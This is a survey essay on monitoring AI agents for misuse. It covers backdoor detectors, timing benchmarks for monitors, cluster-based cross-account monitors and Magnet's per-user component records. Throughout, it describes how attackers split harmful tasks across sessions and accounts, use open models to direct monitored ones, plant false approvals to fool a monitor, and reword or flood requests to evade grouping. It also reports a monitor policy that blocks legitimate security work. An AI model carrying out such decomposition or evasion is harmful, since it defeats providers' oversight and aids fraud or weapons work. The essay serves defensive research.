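*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested whether detectors trained on one model's trajectories work on those of other models. It used 1,198 trajectories from six models, half of them with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that begins when the agent meets a certain trigger. The detectors were right 92.7% of the time on new trajectories from the same model but 49.2% of the time on those from other models, where guessing would give 50%. Timing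 varied most between the models. Some of that variation may come from the providers' hardware and networks, as Sanna acknowledges, so a detector could flag a faster data centre as a change in behaviour.

Training the detector on trajectories from all six models, with the identity of the model that produced each one as an input, brought accuracy back to 90.6%. A provider always knows which of its models ran a session, so it can easily supply that input. Collecting the training data is harder, because the detector needs examples from each model, including attacks. Sanna recommends retraining every quarter and whenever a model has a major update. On the day a new model comes out, no real attacks with it exist yet, so the provider has to rely on attacks that its own testers have staged.

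Drift is not always this severe. *OpenClawBench* (2026) trained a detector on trajectories from five models and tested it on a sixth. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.767, compared with 0.793 for a detector that had also trained on the sixth model. Variety in the training data may explain much of the difference from Sanna's result, since a detector trained on five models is less likely to treat one model's habits as normal. But the *OpenClawBench* result comes from a single run on controlled tasks. Both studies also compared models available at about the same time, so neither shows how well a detector would work on a much more capable successor.

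New tools can cause the same problem as new models. One detector trained by Abbasi and colleagues read the sequence of tool names and had an AUROC of 0.936 when all the tools were familiar. As they hid more of the names, its AUROC fell to 0.674 and its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some names at random during training mostly fixed the false alarms and reduced the loss in AUROC, so engineers can prepare a detector for unfamiliar input if they anticipate it.

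Zavrak's main dataset has a related weakness, because its harmless sessions came from eight models but every attacked session came from one, glm-4-flash. A classifier could get a good score partly by recognising that model's writing style. Zavrak found that metadata did not reveal which harmless sessions came from glm-4-flash, but reports no such check on the text. The dataset also has too few harmless sessions from glm-4-flash to compare harmless and attacked sessions within that model alone. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.975 score comes from detecting attacks rather than recognising glm-4-flash, and whether the detector would recognise attacked sessions from any other model.

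Drift would affect TraceAegis differently, because a more capable agent might skip a lookup it no longer needs, and TraceAegis would flag the shortcut as a violation of its template. The operator could add the new sessions to the template, but TraceAegis never removes a relation between tools once it has learned it. After several generations of models, the template would allow the behavior of all of them, which gives an attacker more ways to avoid detection.

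### Detecting harm before it is complete

A detector that waits until a session ends can support a ban, but its alarm comes too late to stop a theft during the session. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether monitors raise the alarm at the right moment. The Oxford researchers built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and ran 17 monitor configurations on them, mostly language models with different instructions. Some transcripts contain prompt injections, and others contain decomposition attacks by the user.

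Each harmful transcript has a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late to keep the data from the attacker.

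The table shows four of the monitors, all running on the open model Gemma 4. AUC (also called AUROC) ignores timing. The timing columns give the share of harmful transcripts in which the first alarm fell inside the window, at a threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, decomposition | Alarm in window | AUC, injection | Alarm in window |
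|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current message; the agent's action | 0.904 | 33% | 0.921 | 62% |
| The whole conversation; the intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 17% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 43% | 0.985 | 95% |
| Quotations that another model call selects | 0.953 | 50% | 0.990 | 90% |

Pramod and colleagues call the second monitor "content-framed" and the third "action-framed", but they use "content" differently from Zavrak, who found that content is essential. Zavrak means the text of arguments and responses, as opposed to metadata such as length. In the Oxford benchmark, a content-framed monitor judges whether the subject matter of the conversation is harmful, and an action-framed monitor judges what the agent does about it. Both monitors read the text, so both use content in Zavrak's sense, and the AUROC of 0.917 in one study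 does not contradict the AUC of 0.52 in the other.

The benchmark's design probably explains why content-framed monitors do so badly on injections. In the harmless versions of these transcripts, the agent reads the planted instructions but refuses to follow them. Both versions contain the harmful text, so a monitor that reacts to subject matter flags both, while one that looks at the agent's actions can distinguish them.

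Abbasi and colleagues found something similar with AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta that has a language model judge whether each action pursues a goal the user did not set. AlignmentCheck scored 0.930 on the benchmark where their own detectors had dropped to chance, without any training on that benchmark. However, the check applies only to hijacked agents, because when the user is the criminal, every step of the attack serves a goal the user set.

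The monitors time their alarms much less accurately than the AUC figures suggest. On decomposition attacks, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of harmful transcripts at some point, but even the best raised its first alarm inside the window in only half of them. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparations that were not yet harmful. An early alarm may be welcome if the provider only wants to know which users to investigate, but if it stops the agent, it interrupts work that might have turned out to be harmless.

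Refusals caused further false alarms. Pramod and colleagues made copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at the point where the original agent first did something harmful. On most of the models they tried, action-framed monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The benchmark counts these alarms as errors because the agent does no harm. A provider might not consider them errors, since a user who is refused help with phishing could well try again.

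The scores have several limitations. Gemma 4 wrote the agents' replies and the simulated tool responses, language models marked where the harm begins, and no attacker adapted to the monitors. The benchmark puts every part of a split task in the same transcript, so it does not cover distributed attacks. A threshold that flags up to one harmless transcript in ten would also overwhelm any provider with false alarms. The windows are also short, with a median of ten messages for decomposition attacks and two for injections. An agent that makes several requests per second could pass through such a window before a person opened the alert. Only an automatic stop would be fast enough, and that would require a far lower false positive rate.

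## A monitor that links activity across accounts

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues keeps all the parts of a split task in one transcript, but an attacker can use a new session or account for each part. In May 2026 Brown, Bhargav and colleagues published such an attack and a stateful monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. The monitor caught more attacks than a per-session monitor, and earlier. But when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100 to one, it refused more harmless conversations than harmful ones.

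### What one session cannot reveal

Suppose an attacker uses one account to ask an agent to summarise a recording of network traffic, a second to ask it to explain a login script, and a third to ask it to decode a string from a file. Students, administrators and security testers make the same requests every day, and a per-session monitor gives the same text the same score whoever sends it. A better per-session monitor would not solve this problem, and a stricter one would block students' requests along with the attacker's.

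Weak evidence from separate sessions can become strong when it is combined. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that an attacker is three times as likely as any other user to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the chance that its sender is an attacker from 0.01% to 0.03%. Eight independent requests from the same person multiply the odds by 3^8, or 6,561, which raises the chance to about 40%. But if the requests come from eight different people, the chance for each is still only 0.03%. The monitor therefore has to work out which sessions belong to the same person, which an attacker can hide by using many accounts.

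### Earlier research on split tasks

Glukhov, Han and colleagues argued in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) that censoring individual answers gives a false sense of safety, because people can piece together forbidden knowledge from permitted answers. They also predicted that any proper defence would make models less useful to harmless users.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed how an attacker can combine a frontier model, which has the necessary skill but refuses harmful requests, with a weak open model that complies but lacks the skill. In one experiment, the frontier model wrote a secure program and the weak model then added a security flaw to it. Together, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded in 43% of cases, while neither succeeded in more than about 3% alone. GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact figures are uncertain.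 The frontier model never wrote anything harmful, so a monitor that read only its output would have had nothing to flag. Success generally rose with the ability of both models, and Jones and colleagues expected this kind of misuse to become a bigger problem as models improved.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) also measured how easily a monitor can detect such attacks. Of 4,800 generated questions, only 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity were ones that safety-trained models refuse and weak models cannot answer. When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 mostly refused and got 1.3% right. The best of four conventional jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) raised this to 18.7%. When a weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 45% to 51% right, depending on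 the method. The questions were multiple choice, so some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

The parts of split questions were also harder to detect than the jailbreaks. A standard safety classifier that judged one prompt at a time had an AUROC of 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

The researchers then gave the monitor a memory for each user. Attackers can overload a memory of recent prompts by sending many harmless ones, so this monitor kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts and had a language model read them together. This worked better against floods of harmless prompts than remembering recent prompts did, but a large flood could still raise the monitor's false positive rate considerably.

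This design depends on the attacker keeping the same account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could switch accounts, although opening each new one takes effort and may require another payment method. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) also tracks a single user ID and leaves attacks across several accounts to future work.

Anthropic had already found abuse across accounts with a different system, Clio. It groups conversations by content, which revealed that several accounts were producing automated spam (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). But it groups them periodically, which Brown, Bhargav and colleagues consider too slow for live monitoring.

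### The test attack

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built what they believe is the first distributed agent attack. A supervisor model, which can run outside the provider's view, splits the objective into narrow jobs, usually describes each one as ordinary engineering, and gives it to a separate worker agent.

The targets were security exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string, for example inside a program or a network recording. A standard per-session monitor caught this attack a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

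In some of the published examples of the attack, a final worker combines the others' results into an answer. Its session contains much of the operation, as some GTG-1002 sessions probably did. A per-session monitor is more likely to notice this worker, but by then the others have finished their jobs.

### Grouping requests as they arrive

The monitor processes a new request in five steps:

1. A per-session monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
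2. A language model converts the request into an embedding, e, as in Zavrak's detector.
3. The program compares e with the centre of every existing cluster. A cluster is a group of similar requests, and its centre is the average of their embeddings. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
4. The cluster stores suspicious examples with their scores and session IDs.
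5. If the request or its cluster has gathered enough suspicious evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the request.

In its basic form, the matching rule in step 3 is:

j* = the cluster j with the highest sim(e, c_j)

join cluster j* if sim(e, c_j*) ≥ τ; otherwise open a new cluster with centre e

Here c_j is the centre of cluster j, sim measures similarity and τ is the minimum similarity for joining. sim is often the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose τ is 0.8 and there are three clusters. If the request's similarities to their centres are 0.35, 0.86 and 0.62, it joins the second cluster. If the highest similarity were 0.70, it would start a new one. A high τ tends to split one attack across several clusters, while a low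 τ puts unrelated users in the same cluster.

The rule does not depend on which account sent a request, so an attacker cannot separate their requests just by switching accounts. The researchers instructed the language model in step 5 to treat offensive steps repeated across sessions as stronger evidence than steps repeated within one session. They also instructed it not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises.

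Grouping by content can also put innocent users together. When news of a serious vulnerability breaks, hundreds of administrators may ask how the attack works and whether their own servers are exposed. Their requests could form a cluster that looks like one attacker with hundreds of accounts. The language model may correctly classify the requests as defensive, but according to the researchers' instructions, the policy is deliberately conservative and can block legitimate security work. A provider could reduce this risk by checking whether the accounts also share a payment card or an IP address, although a careful attacker would use different ones for each account.

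Comparing a request with cluster centres requires far less computation than comparing it with every past session. If a provider has grouped five million sessions into 2,000 clusters, a new request needs 2,000 comparisons instead of five million. Rebuilding the clusters by comparing every pair of centres would take about two million comparisons. In the researchers' simulations, the computation needed to match a request and the size of the stored memory both grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

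The number of clusters grows as new subjects appear, so a provider would eventually have to merge or delete old ones. Deleting them sooner saves computation and memory, but it helps an attacker who spreads a campaign over several months.

Which examples the monitor stores matters as well as how many. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. A monitor that tracked suspicious signs as they accumulated caught the task, but those that only read more history missed it.

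### More attacks caught, and sooner

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated data-centre traffic with different proportions of harmless conversations. They calculated recall per attack campaign and the false positive rate per conversation.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Stateful monitor | Per-session monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% recall at 2.35–3.09% false positives | 75.0% recall at 2.72% |
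| 100 | 65.8% recall at 1.47% | 55% recall at 1.47% |
| 100, with more sensitive settings | 85.0% recall at 4.30% | 85.0% recall at 9.01% |

The stateful monitor did better in every comparison. At more sensitive settings, it matched the per-session monitor's recall with less than half as many false alarms. But to catch about 85% of campaigns, it needed a higher false positive rate when harmless traffic outnumbered attack traffic 100 to one than when the ratio was ten to one. More harmless traffic means more requests that resemble parts of an attack, which probably makes evidence of a real attack harder to pick out.

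The researchers report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table does not show this clearly. The difference in recall is 6 to 12 percentage points at ten to one and about 11 at 100 to one. These two comparisons also have different false positive rates, which makes them a poor basis for predicting results with much more traffic.

The stateful monitor also caught campaigns earlier. At the setting where it caught 85.0% of campaigns, it made 99% of its detections within 25.4 harmful steps. The per-session monitor needed 37.2 steps to reach 99% of its detections, at a setting where it caught only 68.3% of campaigns. These step counts exclude the campaigns that each monitor missed.

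The monitor added negligible delay to about 99% of traffic, because most requests go through only the scoring and matching steps. The rest wait for the language model to read the evidence. Some of these come from harmless users whose work resembles an attack, so security professionals would probably notice the delay more often than other customers.

### Four hundred wrongful refusals

The test with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one had 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor wrongly refused about 400 of the harmless conversations. Even if it had flagged all 272 harmful conversations, about 60% of its refusals would have been mistakes. At the more sensitive setting, it would wrongly refuse about 1,170 harmless conversations, while the per-session monitor would wrongly refuse about 2,450 at the same recall.

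Misuse is probably much rarer in real traffic. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, the same 272 harmful conversations would come with about 27.2 million harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse about 400,000 conversations, or 1,470 for every harmful one. The rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about 0.0015%, to bring wrongful refusals back to 400.

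The false alarm rate in a provider's actual traffic could be lower than in the simulation, since most customers never ask about anything that resembles hacking, but it could be much higher among customers who work in security. A provider could reduce the harm from false alarms by using the monitor to select cases for further investigation instead of refusing requests automatically, though this would lose some of the advantage of catching attacks early.

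### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the monitor's suspicion scores and cluster assignments and reset its memory, which real attackers normally cannot do.

Changing file names or describing the same work in different words sometimes caused the embeddings to put parts of one attack in neighbouring clusters. This left less evidence in each cluster and delayed the language model's review. In response, the researchers changed the monitor to gather evidence from a set of related clusters instead of relying on a single cluster centre.

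The red-teamers also found that ambiguous examples stayed in the monitor's memory too long, which kept making clusters look suspicious and caused a high false positive rate. The final version removes duplicates, sorts the examples by how suspicious they are and shows the language model only the strongest evidence. Both changes address real faults, but gathering evidence from more clusters could also bring in more unrelated users.

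To attack the language model that reads the evidence, some red-teamers planted text such as false approvals in their requests. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions in which red-teamers split a task within one conversation. These results come from successive versions of the monitor, so they do not measure the final version's success rate.

Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks. People who try to jailbreak a model often reuse a prompt with small changes, even after switching accounts, and the monitor can group these variants. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Earlier text in the same conversation also helped, but only up to a few thousand tokens.

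The researchers conclude that stateful monitoring helps against distributed attacks but does not solve the problem. It works when the parts of an attack have enough in common for the monitor to group them. An attacker who works hard to disguise the parts can still complete some of a task, and strong jailbreaks can also get past the monitor.

### Better open models and better monitors

The monitor can catch an attack only if the attacker needs the provider's model. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested how much two open models gained from directing GPT-5.2 workers on ten hard security exercises.

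| Supervisor | Working alone | Directing GPT-5.2, jobs disguised | Directing GPT-5.2, no disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 90% | 100% |

The weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the ten exercises alone but more than a third with help. GLM-5 solved 90% alone and gained nothing from disguised help, so an attacker with GLM-5 would have little reason to use a monitored model for exercises like these. One exercise accounts for the difference between 90% and 100%, but the gap between the two supervisors is much too large to attribute to the small number of exercises.

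Attackers will have a reason to use monitored models for harder tasks as long as open models lag behind the best closed ones. But a better supervisor may need help with fewer parts of a task, which would leave less evidence in the provider's clusters. If those parts are bigger, each would reveal more, and no published test has measured which effect is stronger.

Splitting a task more finely can also make it more likely to fail. With gpt-oss-120b as the supervisor, the success rate fell from 36.7% with up to ten workers to 20% with up to 20. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found the opposite on biology questions, where using more parts improved accuracy and made each part look more harmless. The results may differ because agents have to pass their output from one job to the next, so each additional job gives a weak supervisor another chance to lose track. A stronger supervisor might manage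 20 workers without this drop in success.

In a separate test of 12 exercises, gpt-oss-120b sent requests to GPT-5.2 within one conversation. It solved 27.8% of the exercises with a fixed plan and 63.9% when it based each request on the previous answer. GPT-5.2 solved 44.4% when given them directly. An open model that plans better could therefore get more help from the same monitored model.

Fewer mistakes could also reduce the evidence available to the monitor, because failed attempts often lead to similar requests, which accumulate in a cluster. Suppose the language model reviews a cluster after five suspicious examples. An attacker who needs 20 attempts triggers a review early, while one who succeeds after three does not trigger it at all. Any threshold based on accumulated evidence has the same problem, although a single request can still trigger a review if it is suspicious enough.

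Monitors can improve too. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used a small model from April 2025 as their monitor, so their results probably understate what a current model could do. In the 2025 study of covert misuse, reading a user's most suspicious prompts together raised the AUROC of a small monitor from 0.76 to 0.79 and that of a larger one from 0.71 to 0.86. This suggests that more capable models benefit more from combined evidence, but the comparison covers only two models, and the researchers had trained the smaller one specifically for this task.

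A provider could probably use a stronger model for the final review, because only about 1% of traffic has to wait for it. But the stronger model would still receive only the examples that the matching step grouped together. If the embeddings put parts of an attack in clusters that the program does not identify as related, the provider needs a better embedding model or another way to link the accounts.

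## A record of what one user has obtained over many sessions

Brown and colleagues link accounts using clusters that depend on the parts of an attack resembling one another. But the parts of a harmful project, such as a piece of code and the text of an email, can have little in common. Magnet, a detector that Isak and Dressman presented in August 2026, instead follows one user ID across sessions and records what the model has produced for that user. It flags the user once the record contains enough components of a known kind of harm.

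Attackers already divide work this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes a toolkit called Hephaestus, whose operators defined more than a dozen agents with different roles and gave no single agent the full objective.

### Why Magnet leaves out the stated purpose

Users write their own prompts, so anyone can claim to be a student working on a class project. Isak and Dressman argue that one good cover story can get an attacker past a monitor that judges purpose. The code, text and tool results the agent produces are harder to disguise because the attacker needs them to work.

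They also object to reducing a user's history to one harm score. A monitor that scores each session and then discards the text has to decide immediately whether a harmless-looking piece matters, even though that may depend on what the same user obtains three weeks later.

Isak and Dressman would still use the stated purpose, but as a separate signal that each organisation can weigh as it likes. An instruction hidden in a web page is suspicious even if its wording looks harmless, and a trusted customer with a good reason can still collect dangerous components.

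### Components, vectors and a threshold

Experts first list the components that each kind of harm requires, much as MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue divides attacks into techniques. After each session, a language model reads only the agent's outputs and marks every listed component with 1 if the session produced it and 0 if it did not. This gives a vector, v, for each session. Magnet joins a user's vectors with the logical operation OR, which gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1:

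V = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_m

V is the user's record after m sessions. Magnet flags the user if the record contains at least a set fraction of the components in any category. Suppose a category has three components, A, B and C:

| Session | A | B | C | Record after the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

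After session 4, the record contains two of the three components, or 67%. A 60% threshold would flag the user now, but a 100% threshold would flag them only once they obtained B. Session 2 was harmless and session 3 repeated a component, so neither changed the record. The order of the sessions and the time between them make no difference. An analyst who receives the alarm also sees which components the user has obtained, which is easier to check than a score alone.

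### How much splitting a task helps the attacker

Isak and Dressman first measured whether splitting a task across separate sessions makes misuse easier. They chose one form of online fraud and one improvised weapon, and an expert divided each task into parts. Their program gave each part to a new agent, and a second model played the attacker, continuing the conversation until the part was complete. A later session could receive a file or finding from an earlier one, but not the conversation that produced it. For comparison, the program also put all the parts in one prompt, or sent them one after another in a single conversation.

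Nine models each ran 20 times on every combination of task and delivery method, for 1,080 runs in all. The attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs when it was delivered in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when it was split across separate sessions. Fewer of the failures were refusals when the sessions were separate, which suggests that the models recognised the overall purpose less often.

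A run counted as a success if the combined results met at least half of a checklist, so 37.4% is not the share of complete, working attacks. Splitting the task produced no meaningful rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol met none of the weapon checklist however the task was delivered. Newer models are not necessarily easier to exploit in this way. The averages cover only two tasks, so they are a weak guide to other kinds of harm.

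### Five attacks separate Magnet from its closest rival

Isak and Dressman then compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmless ones came from public ChatGPT conversations and from attack attempts that had failed. A user who tried and failed to obtain something dangerous therefore counted as harmless, although a provider might well want to know about that user.

Besides a per-session detector, they tested a compressed-history detector, which ranked all of a user's messages by their similarity to descriptions of the listed harms, kept the top 20 and had a language model read those together. All three detectors used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the language model. The formula for F1 is:

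F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95.5% (calculated from the other two figures) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. If so, the per-session detector caught 75 attacks, the detector with a compressed history caught 121, and Magnet caught 126. Both detectors with a memory were clearly better than the one without. Magnet's lead of five attacks is too small to show that its record is better than a compressed history.

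The high F1 scores also depend on half of the scenarios being attacks, which is why Pramod and colleagues avoid F1. Magnet had six apparent false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios, a rate of 3.6%. If one in 10,000 users were an attacker, as in the earlier example, Magnet would catch 75 of the 100 attackers among a million users and flag about 35,700 harmless users. Its F1 would fall from 84% to about 0.4%. The per-session detector had three apparent false alarms, and its F1 would be about 0.5%, slightly higher than Magnet's. These false alarm counts are too small to rank the detectors at that base rate, but they show that the published ranking may not hold for real traffic.

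### Crowding out the evidence

A compressed history has limited space, so an attacker can try to fill it. To test this, Isak and Dressman repeated the messages of one attack session up to 25 times and measured recall on a sample of 100 attacks.

| Copies of the session | Compressed history | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
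| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The compressed history keeps 20 messages, and its recall dropped only at 20 copies. With that many, copies of a single high-ranking message could fill the whole history and push out the other parts of the attack. Removing duplicates before ranking would be a simple fix, though an attacker could respond by rewording each copy.

A repeated session can't remove a component from Magnet's record, so duplication alone should not have lowered its recall from 73% to 62%. The language model probably marked some components differently from one run to the next. If chance can move recall by 11 points, smaller changes in the compressed history's recall mean little, but its fall to 43% probably reflects a real weakness.

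In Isak and Dressman's test, adding harmless sessions barely changed the F1 of any of the three detectors. This result does not support their claim that harmless sessions dilute the evidence in a compressed history.

### A benchmark in which the compressed history did best

The compressed-history detector follows a design in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026). Azarafrooz, of the company Intrinsec AI, built a benchmark with 26 attacks, each of a different type, and 28 harmless cases. All 54 cases span many sessions with an agent that has a defined job and firm rules, such as a customer support agent that must not share credentials. Half of the harmless cases resemble attacks, for example a long run of routine approvals that ends with a request for one more.

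Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every case from three kinds of input: each session separately, the complete log of the user's messages, and the 50 messages that a ranking program scored as most informative. Azarafrooz then had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite the sessions that had looked suspicious on their own. Opus could change how the user justified a request but had to keep details such as file paths, web addresses and tool names.

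| What the model read | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | False alarms on attack-like harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The complete log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

Giving a monitor more history can make it less accurate. The model missed more attacks when it read the complete log than when it read the selection, even though the log contained everything in the selection and the longest log filled only 15% of the model's context window. After the rewriting, the model reading the complete log missed six attacks that the session-by-session check caught, apparently because a few suspicious sessions were mixed in with many that now looked like authorised work.

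Azarafrooz's reasoning about what a monitor should read is nearly the opposite of Isak and Dressman's. The attacker's goal shapes the request, the request shapes the agent's actions, and the actions leave a log. In such a chain, each step can lose information about the goal but cannot add any:

I(goal; request) ≥ I(goal; actions) ≥ I(goal; log)

I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The argument is that a monitor should read the request, because nothing later can reveal more about the goal. The inequality holds if the chain describes the attack correctly, but it applies to what a perfect reader could infer. A real monitor is a language model that a cover story can mislead, and an output can make obvious what the request concealed. Azarafrooz's own results support this objection, since new justifications for the same actions cut the recall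 of two detectors almost in half.

Azarafrooz describes the figures as directional. The cases are synthetic, all the models come from Anthropic, and there are so few attacks that the three detectors' confidence intervals overlap. No published test compares Azarafrooz's original design with Magnet. The benchmark does not include Magnet, and the version of the compressed history that Isak and Dressman tested was their own, with 20 messages instead of 50 and a different ranking rule.

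### The cost of a record that only grows

Magnet's record never loses a component, so its mistakes accumulate too. As an illustration, suppose that a harmless session wrongly marks a given component with probability 0.001, and that these errors are independent. The chance that all three components of a category are marked after n harmless sessions is

P(full) = (1 − 0.999^n)^3

| Harmless sessions | A given component marked | At least two of three marked | All three marked |
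|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 69% | 25% |

A programmer who starts ten sessions a day reaches 1,000 in just over three months. By then, the record would wrongly show a complete category for a quarter of such users, and a threshold of two components would flag more than two thirds of them. A longer list of harms increases the error rate. With 20 categories of three components each, about 1.7% of harmless users would have at least one complete category after 100 sessions.

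Real errors would probably cluster among security professionals, so most other users would do better than this.

Magnet's marks would be correct for some of these professionals. A consultant who tests whether a client's employees fall for fraudulent emails may need every component that a criminal needs. A more accurate language model could not tell the two apart, because the outputs are the same and only the purpose differs. The provider would have to consider the stated purpose after all, or check in advance who the consultant is.

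A full record is also only a rough measure of danger, because it doesn't reflect the user's skill. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found that novices could assemble projects that technically worked but lacked the expertise to improve them. Magnet would give such a novice the same record as an expert who had obtained the same components.

### Whose record is it?

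Magnet links sessions by user ID, so an attacker who obtains A, B and C through three accounts leaves three records with one component each. Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker does not split requests across accounts. They suggest that future versions could use identifiers that are harder to obtain in large numbers, such as payment methods, device fingerprints, authentication tokens or IP addresses.

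A broader correlator also merges the records of more innocent people. If 200 employees share an office IP address and each has had five sessions, their joint record covers 1,000 sessions. In the illustration above, that record would have a 25% chance of showing a complete category that no single employee had obtained.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping a separate record for each identity stopped no attacks once attackers used identities that the provider could not link. A perfect record shared across all users stopped every attack, but using it meant refusing 22% to 25% of harmless requests for the same components.

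### Expiry and the text behind each mark

A provider could let marks expire. If each mark lasted for 100 sessions, a harmless user in the illustration would have at most a 2.8% chance of ever showing a full category during 1,000 sessions, compared with 25% without expiry. But expiry also lets a patient attacker avoid detection. If marks last 30 days and the threshold is three components, the attacker can obtain them on days 0, 15 and 31, and the record will never contain all three. With a threshold of two, the attacker would have to wait more than 30 days between components, or about two months in total, but the provider would flag many more harmless users.

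A provider could instead keep the marks and have a second model or a person reread the outputs behind them before acting on an alarm. This would remove many false marks, but only if the text still exists. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days unless the law or the enforcement of its usage policy requires longer storage. It has also agreed with some customers to retain no data. If its classifiers flag a conversation as a violation, it can keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

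According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the same limits apply to consumers' flagged conversations. Anthropic keeps consumers' other chats until the user deletes them, then removes them from its storage systems within 30 days.

Anthropic has stricter terms for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it has kept prompts and outputs for at least 30 days since 9 June 2026 on every platform that offers these models. A safety investigation can extend that period. Anthropic no longer offers zero data retention in workspaces where customers can use these models.

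Keeping conversations for thirty days is enough to investigate a fast attack, but a slow one could last longer. The longer periods for flagged conversations would often not apply, because an attacker who splits up a task designs the parts to avoid flags. After nine months, a provider could have a full record but no text to check its first mark against. Anthropic's policy enforcement exception might allow it to keep an excerpt for each mark, but its retention terms do not specifically cover marks from sessions that no classifier flagged.

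Keeping more data would also reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. In the illustration, 26% of harmless users are falsely marked as having obtained at least one of three components after 100 sessions. A leak or a court order could then expose them by name as people who had supposedly obtained parts of a weapon. The marks can be more sensitive than the conversations they came from, because they leave out the context that would explain them.

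### Routes the experts did not list

Magnet depends much less on the agent's mistakes than an error counter does, because it marks a component as obtained after one success and records nothing for failed attempts. A more reliable agent would therefore not weaken the record as evidence, and might fill it in fewer sessions.

The method depends on the experts knowing how the harm can come about. Isak and Dressman compare their list to signatures, which work well on known attacks but do not detect new ones on their own. If the experts list A, B and C, and a more capable agent reaches the same result through D and E, the record stays empty. Pramod and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can know every harmful intention in advance, so any list is incomplete and benchmark scores probably overstate real safety.

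Experts could add alternative routes, but this would cause more false alarms. Suppose each of the three components could take five forms, and each form has a 0.001 probability of being wrongly marked in a harmless session. After 100 sessions, about 6% of harmless users would have a complete category, compared with 0.09% if each component had only one form. Isak and Dressman propose automatic discovery of new routes as future work. More capable models should help with this, but attackers can also use them to search for unlisted routes.

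A capable agent might also finish the whole task in one session. Magnet would then mark all the components at once, and its record would add little because a per-session monitor would see the complete attack. The model would also be more likely to recognise the purpose and refuse, as the lower success rate with a single prompt suggests. But to stop the damage during a long session, the provider would have to update Magnet's record after every few tool calls, which requires more computation.

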